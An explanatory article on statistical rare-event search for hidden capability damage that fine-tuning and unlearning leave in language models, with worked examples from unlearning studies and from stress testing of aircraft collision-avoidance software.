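# Rare-event search for hidden capability damage in fine-tuned and unlearned language models

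## Sparse damage and why it is hard to measure

Rare-event search methods find failures that seldom occur and estimate how often they do. Engineers developed them for highly reliable systems, such as a bridge in an earthquake or an aircraft in turbulence, where ordinary simulation takes too long to produce a failure. Large language models pose a similar problem. Changing a model after its initial training may break it on a small set of inputs that nobody has listed, while its score on a standard test stays about the same. Developers who see that score conclude that the change had no other effects.

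A language model continues text. Its input, the prompt, is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Software then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The software can draw the token at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding, also known as temperature zero). The number of possible texts is enormous. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible ten-token sequences for this model at about 10^47.

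Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a task such as writing code. Unlearning trains it further to remove particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact. Both change weights (the model's internal numbers) that the model also uses for unrelated prompts, so side effects are always possible. The base model is the model before this further training, and the modified model is the model after it.

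### Losses that an average cancels

Capability damage is an unintended loss: the base model handles an input well, the modified model does not, and the developer did not mean to affect that input. The definition concerns a pair of answers to the same prompt. Write B(x) = 1 if the base model answers prompt x correctly and 0 if it does not, and M(x) for the same verdict on the modified model. Let T be the set of prompts that the developer wanted to change, such as questions about the material to forget. The probability of damage is then

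p = Pr[B(x) = 1, M(x) = 0, x outside T], with x drawn from P.

The reference distribution P is a stated rule for how probable each prompt is, such as a random draw from a month of user questions. The number p has no meaning without P, because the same two models can differ on one chemistry question in a hundred and on one everyday question in a million. A judge, which can be a program, a person or another model, gives the verdicts. Damage left by unlearning is also called knowledge holes.

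Suppose that both models answer the same 10,000 prompts, all outside T, with these results:

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 8,880 | 120 | 9,000 |
| Base model wrong | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Both models score 90%, but the modified model lost 120 answers, so the estimate of p is 1.2%. It also gained 120, which left its average accuracy unchanged. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) express the difference in accuracy as the probability of a loss minus the probability of a gain. Their statistical test checks whether losses outnumber gains among the answers that changed. On this table it would find no degradation, which is correct for average accuracy but doesn't help a user whose question is among the 120 lost. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in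 Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) object to averaging because a model that learns the name of one US president has not made up for forgetting another.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, already counted in pairs. It defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Harmon and colleagues use the same denominator for language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the items that the old model got right, which turns the 1.2% above into 1.33%. The difference is small here but grows when the old model is less accurate, so the denominator of any published rate needs checking.

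The table is invented, but the cancellation it shows is common. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) observed it in compressed models, which store their weights with fewer digits. Answers flipped in both directions while accuracy stayed about the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school maths problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, while 9.1% of the items went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. These figures show that an equal score is weak evidence of equal behaviour, but they don't show how much damage fine-tuning or unlearning does,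 because compression is a different process.

Some lost answers have nothing to do with the change to the model. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama model twice with the same command on 25,282 test items, and 1.31% of the items flipped between correct and incorrect. Accuracy moved by only 0.02 points, so about half of the flips, or 0.65% of all items, were losses. Serving the model with different software or hardware raised the flip rate to as much as 2.8%. Rounding error causes these flips because it can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. A measured damage rate of 1.2% is therefore hard to interpret without comparing two runs of the base model.

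Some apparent losses on multiple-choice tests are lucky guesses by the base model that the modified model didn't repeat. Harmon and colleagues estimate and subtract these losses using only the two accuracies and the number of options. With four options and two scores of 90%, their formula gives (0.10/3) × 0.10, or 33 prompts in 10,000. That is probably too low for two versions of one model, because the formula treats the base model's lucky guesses and the modified model's errors as independent, while both versions are likely to guess on the same questions. Suppose both answer the same 8,667 questions reliably and guess independently on the other 1,333. Each then scores about 9,000, and luck alone produces 1,333 × 1/4 × 3/4, or about 250 losses, twice the number in the table. Open-ended questions are much better for measuring losses because a blind guess almost never succeeds.

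They do depend more on the judge. In one of Singh's checks, changing the rule for extracting the final number from the same outputs raised a model's accuracy on the school maths problems from 23% to 57%.

### What random sampling costs

The direct way to estimate p is Monte Carlo sampling: draw n prompts independently from the reference distribution, run both models on each, and divide the number of damaged prompts by n. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive what this costs. Each draw yields a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, which has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/n. For a small probability the error matters in relation to p itself, since being off by 0.001 is harmless at p = 0.1 and hopeless at p = 0.00001. Taking the square root of the variance and dividing by p gives

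relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np),

and therefore

n ≈ 1/(p × relative error²).

The product np is the expected number of failures in the sample, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, however rare they are. The 120 losses in the table give the rate of 1.2% a relative error of about 9%, so an ordinary benchmark can measure damage that affects one prompt in a hundred. A 10% error takes 10 million prompts at p = 10^-5 and 10^11 at p = 10^-9. The error in these figures is one standard deviation, and a stricter standard requires more samples. *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025), a paper on wireless links, reports that estimating a probability of 10^-9 to within 5% with 95% confidence takes 1.54 × 10^12 samples.

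A paired comparison needs two answers per prompt, so at 100 answers a second, 10 million prompts take a little over two days and 10^11 take 63 years. The judge's errors become a problem in much smaller runs. If the judge wrongly reports damage once in 10,000 prompts, a run of 10 million yields 1,000 false alarms alongside the 100 real cases.

Dropping prompts that seem safe makes a test smaller, but it can miss sparse damage. Kübler and colleagues ran the base model ten times with some randomness on a large multiple-choice benchmark and found that the verdict never changed on 5,604 of 12,032 items. They recommend leaving such items out because they add almost nothing to a test of average degradation. But when they tested two compressed models, the reduced set missed 11% of the flips for one and 14% for the other. These missed flips matter for sparse damage because they include questions that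 the base model had answered correctly every time.

Beck and Zuev stress that the accuracy of Monte Carlo sampling does not depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the failure region. Engineers keep returning to the method for this reason, and its accuracy is the same however the damaged prompts are scattered. Importance sampling draws from a distribution richer in failures and reweights the results, while multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure through less rare stages. Both can need far fewer samples than Monte Carlo, but their accuracy depends on where they search.

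A test often finds no failures. The estimated failure probability is then zero, which should not be believed, but the sample still sets an upper limit on the true probability. If that probability is p, then n independent draws contain no failure with probability (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for clinical trials, sets this expression equal to 0.05 for a one-sided 95% limit and solves for p, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. After n draws without a failure, the 95% upper limit is therefore about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

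| Damage probability p | Prompts for an estimate with 10% relative error | Prompts without a failure for a 95% upper limit of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 8,300 | 250 |
| 10^-3 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 10^-5 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 10^-9 | 10^11 | 3 billion |

Setting a limit takes fewer prompts than making an estimate, but the result is weaker. A clean run of 10,000 prompts is consistent with no damage, but also with damage on 3 prompts in 10,000, which would mean 300 bad answers a day at a million questions a day. The limit also assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from P, an assumption Kübler and colleagues adopt for benchmark items while granting that people may have picked the items by hand. If the items were hand-picked, 3/n bounds the failure rate only for questions of that kind, and users may ask other kinds.

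### An example, the likeliest example and the rate

Engineers do not always want a probability. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three tasks in the testing of machines such as cars and aircraft. There x stands for a sequence of disturbances, for instance the movements of other traffic, and P(x) for how probable that sequence is. With prompts in place of disturbances and damage in place of a crash, the tasks are these:

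- Falsification: find any x on which damage occurs.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all damaged x, find the one with the highest P(x).
- Failure probability estimation: compute p, the total probability of all damaged x.

Falsification is useful for debugging because a single damaged prompt proves that damage exists and gives the developer something to reproduce and repair. But that prompt barely constrains p, because it may be a string that no user would ever type. A failed search is even harder to interpret. The rule of three applies to random draws from P, but a search that steers towards suspicious prompts draws from a different distribution. Ten thousand failed attempts by such a search therefore set no upper limit on p without a separate argument about what damage the search would have found.

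The probability of the most likely failure is a lower bound on p, because p includes every failure. For text this bound is usually loose. If a modified model has one damaged prompt with probability 10^-8 and a million others with probability 10^-11 each, the most likely failure accounts for only about a thousandth of p, and repairing it would leave almost all of the damage in place. The most likely failure can be far more informative in traffic, where a few typical situations may cause most collisions.

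A good estimate of p can also leave the developer without the worst case, or without any example of failure. The clearest example is the 3/n limit, which applies when no failure has been found. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful. They argue that a method that estimates p by generating failures also completes the falsification, and that the most probable failure it generates can be taken as the most likely failure overall. This works well for their own case, a neural network that detects runways from a landing aircraft, because the inputs vary only in glide slope angle and distance to the runway. A few hundred samples can cover a two-dimensional space. Among 10^47 ten-token texts, the likeliest failure in a collection of a few hundred may be nowhere near the likeliest one overall.

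### Random prompts and random answers

In the definition of p above, only the prompt x is random. Once x is fixed, each model gives one answer, and that determines whether the prompt counts as damaged. Sheng and Lu use greedy decoding to get this property, so each question either is a negative flip or is not, and p is the weighted share of damaged prompts. The property does not quite hold in practice, because commercial services still return varying answers at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes this variation.

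Failure can also be random when the prompt is fixed, because the modified model samples its answer. The quantity of interest is then the probability that a sampled answer fails. Yang and colleagues study this probability with agents in mind, which are programs built on a language model that run code and manage files by themselves. If an agent deletes a database in one out of a million runs of the same instruction, its failure probability on that instruction is 10^-6. The reference distribution in this case is the model's own distribution over answers, which the software can compute token by token. When the prompts vary instead, somebody has to supply the prompt distribution P, and any error in P carries over to the estimate.

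When both the prompt and the sampled answer vary, each prompt x has its own failure rate r(x), and the overall failure probability is the average of r(x) over P. Very different models can have the same average. One model may always fail on a single prompt in 100,000, while another fails on every prompt once in 100,000 attempts. Monte Carlo sampling with a new prompt and one answer per draw cannot distinguish them, since it gives an estimate of 10^-5 for both. In the first model, repeating the failing prompt reproduces the fault at once, and the remedy is to find that prompt, but in the second no particular prompt is responsible.

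Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the decomposition that separates the cases:

total variance = variance of r(x) across prompts + average variance of the answers within a prompt.

Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term. Wang found that this term is typically the larger one in paired comparisons on ordinary benchmarks, so repeated answers help there. They help much less when the damage affects only a few prompts, because nearly all of the extra answers go to unaffected prompts.

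The paired definition also fails when answers are sampled. Suppose that both models answer a question correctly half the time, independently of each other. The base model is then right and the modified model wrong in a quarter of all trials, even though the modification had no effect. Damage therefore has to mean a fall in the success rate on a given prompt. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) measures this with a method from clinical psychology. It generates several answers per item from each model and divides the difference between the two success rates by the standard error of that difference. A ratio above 1.96 counts as a reliable change. The method works for large drops, but small ones take many more samples to detect. By the rule of three, it takes 300 correct answers in a row to show that a model fails on a single prompt less than 1% of the time.

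## Unlearned models: searching for lost knowledge

The purpose of unlearning is to break a model on certain inputs and leave it alone on all others. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested how well four unlearning methods keep to that boundary. They call a prompt a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The base model gives a high-quality answer.
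3. The unlearned model gives a low-quality answer.
4. The answer cannot come from the material that the model was supposed to forget.

Conditions 2 and 3 correspond to B(x) = 1 and M(x) = 0 in the definition of capability damage, and condition 4 puts the prompt outside T. Condition 1 excludes meaningless strings, which any model can answer poorly. The definition contains no reference distribution, so it can be used to tell whether one prompt is a hole but not how common holes are.

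Ko and colleagues used three of the methods to make Mistral-7B-Instruct forget 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons. LLMU and GAKL both use gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and makes the harmful text less probable. LLMU also trains the model to give irrelevant replies to the harmful prompts, while GAKL keeps the model's output probabilities close to the base model's on a set of questions to retain. NPOGD treats the harmful answers as rejected options in a form of preference training. For these three methods, Ko and colleagues stopped training once a classifier no longer found any harmful answers. The fourth method, RMU, disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous biology texts and keeps them steady on other texts. For RMU, they used an existing unlearned version of Zephyr-7B.

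### Questions near the forgotten material

The first set of test questions covers what Ko and colleagues call adjacent knowledge. A language model took four keywords from each of the 50 harmful samples and wrote harmless questions around them, 200 in total. If a sample explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, the new question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. The biology texts gave another 1,000 questions, from five keywords in each of 200 samples. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any whose answer the forgotten material might support, which left 161 questions from the harmful samples and 105 from the biology texts. The biology set probably shrank so much because its source is a corpus of medical papers, which cont
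ains a lot of benign content that the questions could overlap with.

GPT-4o mini also graded each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually means an incomplete or unintelligible answer. The base models never scored 1 on the adjacent questions, but the unlearned models did on 32% to 75% of them, depending on the method.

These percentages are ordinary sample estimates, because nobody looked at an unlearned model's answers when choosing the questions. LLMU's rate of 38.5% on 161 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. But the reference distribution is questions that a language model writes from keywords in harmful texts, and few users' questions look like that.

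### A search steered by bad answers

The second set came from a search for latent holes, meaning damage that may lie far from the forgotten subject. Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. A separate language model, the policy, receives a seed question and writes a new one. The unlearned model answers it, and the judge turns question q and answer r into a reward:

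J(q, r) is 0 if q is invalid and 10 if q is valid and r is gibberish. Otherwise, it equals c(q, r), which ranges from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse answers.

This graded score measures how close a test came to failure, so the policy can improve before it finds a complete failure. The seeds were the adjacent questions and questions based on the retained material. Extra rewards for new wording and new meaning discouraged the policy from repeating one successful prompt.

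To build the final test set, the researchers collected every prompt that had earned the full 10 points at any time during training. For LLMU, this gave 1,837 prompts, which the validity and overlap filter reduced to 1,640. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and chose a subset by comparing its diversity with that of the adjacent questions, which left 350. For RMU, the same steps reduced 1,627 prompts to 359 and then to 75.

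Many of the surviving questions are mundane. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here" over and over. The LLMU model answered a question about losing weight with a remark about the sweet smell of freedom. The three Mistral models also failed on questions about cooking, folklore and entertainment, while the RMU model's failures stayed mostly within virology and vaccines, close to what it was meant to forget.

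"Knowledge" is an imprecise word for what these models lost, since one prompt in the set asks what makes the model feel most alive, which has no factual answer. On a separate fluency scale from 1 to 5, the GAKL model's answers to the latent questions averaged 1.04, so it had largely stopped producing sentences. The LLMU model's answers averaged 2.69 and were often readable but irrelevant.

### How much the benchmarks missed

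The table compares both question sets with three standard tests. MT-Bench grades conversation from 1 to 10, and ARC-easy and MMLU are multiple-choice tests.

| Method | Adjacent: share scoring 1 | Latent: share scoring 1 | MT-Bench, before → after | ARC-easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.08 | 79.9% → 69.2% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.49 | 79.9% → 72.5% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
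| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 6.70 → 6.04 | 79.9% → 77.0% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 7.26 → 6.96 | 81.3% → 81.2% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

RMU is the clearest case of hidden damage. The RMU model's multiple-choice scores fell by about a point or less, but it gave the worst possible answer to almost half of the adjacent questions. The damage from LLMU and GAKL was less hidden, because a developer who saw ARC-easy fall by 7 to 11 points would already suspect a problem.

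The LLMU result is more convincing because it also held when Ko and colleagues trained all the weights. The runs in the table used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. In the full-weight runs, which used three random seeds, the average MT-Bench score hardly changed (6.70 to 6.62), but three different judge models still gave the lowest score to 58–61% of the latent answers and 21–24% of the adjacent ones. The adjacent scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points on the 10-point scale, so one unlearning run does not reliably predict the next.

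The latent questions satisfy condition 2 only on the whole. The reward depends on the unlearned model's answer and not on the base model's, so the search can also drift towards questions that were already hard for the base model. The Mistral base model averaged about 6 on the latent questions, compared with 7.3 on the adjacent ones. But it scored 1 on at most 1% of the latent questions, so nearly all of the unlearned model's worst answers are real losses, even if the base model's answers to some of those questions were mediocre.

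Training the LLMU model further on the prompts already found improved its answers to them, but a new search found other prompts on which it failed. With one version of this training, 65.5% of the newly found prompts received the lowest score. The other version reduced this to 15%, but the rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 90%.

### Harmless questions with borrowed phrasing

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning damage affects text that resembles the forgotten text in form, rather than in subject. The models accept both images and text, and the material to forget was 6,128 unsafe questions and answers about images.

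GPT-4o extracted patterns from the unsafe answers, then applied each one to a benign subject. A coarse pattern is the framework of a whole answer, such as an introduction followed by numbered steps. A fine pattern is a harmless phrase such as "fill A with B". One prompt lists two completed steps, mixing baking soda with citric acid and packing the powder into a round mould, followed by a request for the remaining steps. To keep the prompts from all being recipes, the researchers randomly paired 15 subject areas with 10 kinds of task. They produced 800 prompts and inspected them all by hand.

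On the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU reduced the average quality of answers to these prompts from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. The score on MMVet, a general test of image understanding, rose slightly from 23.8 to 25.3, and the score on an object recognition test stayed level. The score on a third test, with questions from blind users, fell from 39.6 to 31.7. Another method, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" to unsafe questions, made it refuse 32.5% of the harmless prompts, apparently just because they shared a sentence pattern with forbidden text.

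You et al. conclude that every existing method they tried causes severe holes while preserving general ability, but their results don't fully support this. NPO drove all three general scores to zero, so any benchmark would have exposed the damage. KL-Min, a form of gradient ascent, barely removed anything from LLaVA, where attacks still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 65% before unlearning. On the second model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, KL-Min left answer quality almost unchanged. RMU is the strong example of severe holes alongside preserved general ability on both models.

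Scores on the 800 prompts allow a fair comparison between unlearning methods because every model gets the same prompts. Ko and colleagues ran a separate search for each method, which produced a separate final set of latent questions, so scores on those questions can't be compared fairly between methods.

### Lost answers after other changes

Harmon and colleagues compared models on ordinary benchmarks before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After correction for guessing, Qwen2.5-14B lost 8.0% of its answers and gained 8.9%. These totals nearly cancel, but the balance varied by subject. The model gained 17.8% and lost 6.2% in mathematics, while it gained 5.3% and lost 14.0% in a small category of questions about sport and films.

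Both models sampled their answers with some randomness, which causes some losses by itself. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that its extra training had barely changed, provides a rough check. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a loss of 8%, though a smaller model may be less consistent. Changes in answer format are harder to rule out as a cause. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that put the answer inside program code and others that replied with a number when the test required a letter. The knowledge may still be there in such cases, and showing the model a few worked examples recovers some of it, but a user who gets code instead of an answer is still worse off.

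The pattern that Dutta and colleagues found in compressed language models also appears in a model that accepts images. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-bit version of LLaVA on 9,000 yes-or-no questions about images. The 4-bit version changed 265 answers, or 2.9%. Its accuracy was 85.92%, compared with 86.07% for an 8-bit version. Changing a yes-or-no answer either makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so if the 16-bit original scored about the same as the 8-bit version, roughly 140 of the 265 changes made a right answer wrong.

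The scores behind unchanged answers also moved. The gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" can shrink a long way before the answer flips, so it could serve as a graded score for a search, though it needs checking against real errors. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relates shifts in output probabilities to changed token choices in 802 compressed or perturbed configurations, and reports that closeness to the original model does not reliably track accuracy on tasks. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, Blagojevich and Sunderland also subtract the flips that occur without compression.

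Teaching a model new facts can do far more damage to its knowledge of related facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, fine-tuned four models on false replacements for true facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then tested facts up to five links away in a network of 432,562 facts, where two facts are linked if they share a person, place or thing. They paired updated facts with facts the model had known before, and in 36% of about 139,000 pairs, the model now got the known fact wrong. Facts that shared their answer with many others were more vulnerable than obscure ones.

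The 36% covers only facts that the model originally got right and that were in the neighbourhood of an update. Exact matching may also have counted some changes in answer format as errors. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 50 unrelated questions to rule out a general collapse. That check can't rule out sparse damage, because even 50 correct answers would be compatible with a loss rate of almost 6%. Their finding about popular facts is more useful for a search because it suggests where to look before anyone changes the model.

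A stable benchmark score can also hide damage to a skill that the benchmark doesn't test. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its MMLU score stayed the same to four decimal places. Anand tested for damage by having the model choose between its remembered answer and a different one asserted in a supplied passage. On the quarter of these decisions where the model was most confident, its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Standard checks for editing can miss much worse damage. In three of five combinations of model and editing method, MMLU fell to the level of guessing, even though the edited facts were all in place and the usual check on unrelated answers showed no problem.

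The average can even hide damage within a single answer. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, trained a model to recite 20 invented secret codes, called canaries, and then fine-tuned it on unrelated data about computer screens. They measured the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct token a high probability. Averaged over the first 20 tokens, the loss rose by only 0.0001. But the last token of the code came after those 20, and its loss rose from about 0.0001 to 0.119. Exact recall fell from 100% to 88%. Over three training runs, 7 of 60 attempts failed, all on the same 3 codes. When the model had 16 attempts at each code, 58 of 60 still appeared at least once. In another test, the average loss rose noticeably, but almost all of the rise was in the introductory words, and recall stayed perfect. A search guided by average loss would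 have missed the damage in the first test and wrongly flagged damage in the second.

### Why a hit rate is not a prevalence

The latent failure rates of 82% to 99% mostly measure how often a second grading confirmed the first, because Ko and colleagues kept a prompt only if the unlearned model had already failed on it. The rates therefore do not show that unlearned models fail on most questions. A model with damage on one user question in ten could have the same rate as a model with damage on one in a million, if the search found a few hundred examples in each.

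Their tests of earlier stages of LLMU training show that the searched score is a poor measure of the extent of damage. The share of adjacent answers with the lowest score rose from 0.6% at step 600 to 38.5% at step 740, while the average score on the latent questions fell only from 1.27 to 1.13. The search had found nearly worst-case prompts at both stages, so its score had almost no room to fall.

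Counting the unsuccessful prompts gives a lower figure. The policy trained for 50 epochs of 128 episodes. If each episode produced one prompt, 1,837 of the 6,400 prompts, or 29%, earned full marks for LLMU. This rate is still a property of the policy, which reinforcement learning had changed to raise this rate. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers use on aircraft systems, rewards a search for finding probable failures. The reward here includes only a weak counterpart, a penalty with a weight of 0.001 for moving away from a reference policy. A departure of 100 units (natural logarithms of a probability ratio) lowers the reward by 0.1 points, compared with 10 for a gibberish answer. And the reference policy reflects a language model's writing habits, which differ from users' questions.

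Recovering a rate means undoing the search's preference for bad prompts. If the search generated n prompts x₁, …, xₙ, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ D(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/qᵢ(xᵢ).

D(xᵢ) is 1 for a damaged prompt and 0 otherwise, P is the reference distribution, and qᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability with which the search generated that prompt. This is importance sampling, which engineers also use to estimate crash rates in simulated driving. It requires a much fuller record than a list of failures:

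- Every generated prompt, including harmless, invalid and repeated ones, because all of them count towards n.
- The value of qᵢ(xᵢ) at the moment of generation. The policy changes during training, so its final version gives the wrong values for earlier prompts. The calculation must also average over the seed questions and include any sampling rule that excludes improbable tokens.
- Both models' answers and the judge's verdicts for every prompt, since the reward leaves out the base model.
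- The probability P(xᵢ) of the same text under ordinary use. The search cannot supply this. It has to come from a separate model of what users type.

A simpler approach is to stop training the policy and draw a fresh sample from the final version. Suppose the sample contains 10,000 prompts, 3,000 of them damaged, and the damaged prompts have an average weight P/q of 0.00002. The hit rate is 30%, but the estimated prevalence is 0.3 × 0.00002, or 6 in a million.

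Importance weights cannot correct for damage that the search policy never triggers. If the policy generates only virology prompts, lost knowledge of tax law adds nothing to the estimate, which will usually be too low. Coverage is the share of the true failure probability that lies in the kinds of failure the search finds, and it can't be determined from the searched prompts alone.

Developers who cannot calculate q can instead use the search only to identify suspicious subjects, then draw new user questions from each subject and run both models on all of them. The damage rate in each subject, multiplied by that subject's share of all questions, gives its contribution to p. For instance, if 1% of users' questions resembled the adjacent set, LLMU's 38.5% would contribute about 0.4 percentage points. The other 99% would need a separate random sample.

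## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for likely failures

The search for knowledge holes used a judge's grades as a guide. Engineers who test controllers usually calculate such a grade from the requirement itself, which they write in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. For example, "the speed stays below 120" becomes "120 − speed(t) > 0 at every moment t". The robustness of a run is the smallest value of the margin 120 − speed(t). If a simulated car reaches speeds of 90, 110 and 117, the margins are 30, 10 and 3, so the robustness is 3. A small positive robustness means that the car nearly broke the requirement, and a negative one means that it did.

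Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem. An optimiser changes the inputs, such as the throttle position over time, and repeats the simulation until the robustness falls below zero. The survey by Corso and colleagues covers many optimisers, including simulated annealing, which makes a random change to the inputs and keeps it if the robustness falls. If the robustness rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ), where β controls how much randomness the search allows. With β = 0.5, the method accepts a rise from 3 to 5 about 37% of the time. Accepting some worse runs helps the search leave a region where every small change raises the robustness but no failure exists. Teams compare falsification tools on shared problems in the yearly ARCH-COMP contest.

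Robustness can be a poor guide when a requirement combines several quantities. Suppose that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A violation needs both distances to be too small, so the margin at each moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100). At 800 feet horizontally, the margin is 300 for every vertical distance up to 400 feet, so the optimiser cannot lower it by reducing the vertical distance within that range. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy, which scores each quantity separately and chooses which score to lower in each round.

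A yes-or-no signal gives the optimiser no guidance. If the requirement is that a warning light never comes on, every run in which it stays off gets the same score, even if the light nearly came on. The optimiser can do no better than random search. A judge that marks a language model's answers only as right or wrong causes the same problem in a search over prompts.

### Adding probability to the search

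Falsification may return a failure that would almost never happen. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the next lane too late for any driver or program to avoid a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most probable path to a failure. A path is a sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, …, such as gusts of wind or pilots' manoeuvres. The engineer supplies a model p(x | s) of how likely each disturbance is when the simulation is in state s. The search looks for the path to failure with the highest product of these likelihoods.

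The method needs only three simulator functions, which reset the simulator to its starting state, advance it by a time step, and report whether the run has ended. After each step, the simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance d, which measures how far the system was from failing.

Lee and colleagues treat the search as a sequential decision process, in which an agent chooses a disturbance at each step and collects a reward:

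- log p(x | s) at each step before the end;
- a fixed bonus R if the run ends in failure;
- −d if the run ends without a failure.

Adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. A failing path whose two disturbances each have probability 0.1 has a reward of −4.6 before the bonus, while one with probabilities 0.5 and 0.001 has −7.6, so the first path ranks higher. The miss distance guides the search until it finds a failure. After that, making the failure more violent doesn't raise the reward, and only a more probable path does. The bonus must be large enough that a probable path without a failure can't have a higher reward than an improbable path with one.

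Lee and colleagues solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. They tested a compiled program whose internal state they could not access, so they could not save a situation and return to it directly. Instead, the search chooses the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, which determines the disturbance that the simulator draws. Each node of the tree is a sequence of seeds, and replaying that sequence recreates the situation exactly.

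From each node, the search follows the seed with the highest value of

average reward so far + c × √(log N / n),

where N counts the visits to the node and n counts how often the search has chosen this seed there. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried. The number of possible seeds is vast, so the search adds a new one only while the node has fewer than k × N^α of them. With the settings in the study, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node with 100 visits has about 25 seeds. When the search reaches a new node, it finishes the run with random seeds and uses the result to update the averages along the path. It also remembers the best complete run, which often comes from one of these random endings.

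A neural network trained by reinforcement learning can replace the tree. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk, where the search controlled the pedestrians and the sensor noise. In all three scenarios, the collisions the network found were more probable than those tree search found. The paper also reports that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search needed, but its figures for one scenario give 43%. Its step counts for tree search are averages over 100 runs, multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. In that scenario, a single tree search found a collision after about 18,500 steps on average, compared with 800,000 for the network. The evidence that the network finds more probable collisions is therefore clearer than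 the evidence that it needs fewer steps.

### Near collisions with ACAS X

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that detects other aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their course, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The established system is TCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace it and to reduce both collision risk and unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X during development and reported their findings to the design team.

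They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, meaning two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They drew the starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data and chose them to make a near collision likely. The search then controlled how the pilots flew when no advisory was active. Once ACAS X issued an advisory, the simulated pilots obeyed its vertical instruction after five seconds, or after three seconds for later advisories.

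The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated runs for each encounter. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. Many of the failures involved several unlucky events at once. For example, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's response delay, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the one above it.

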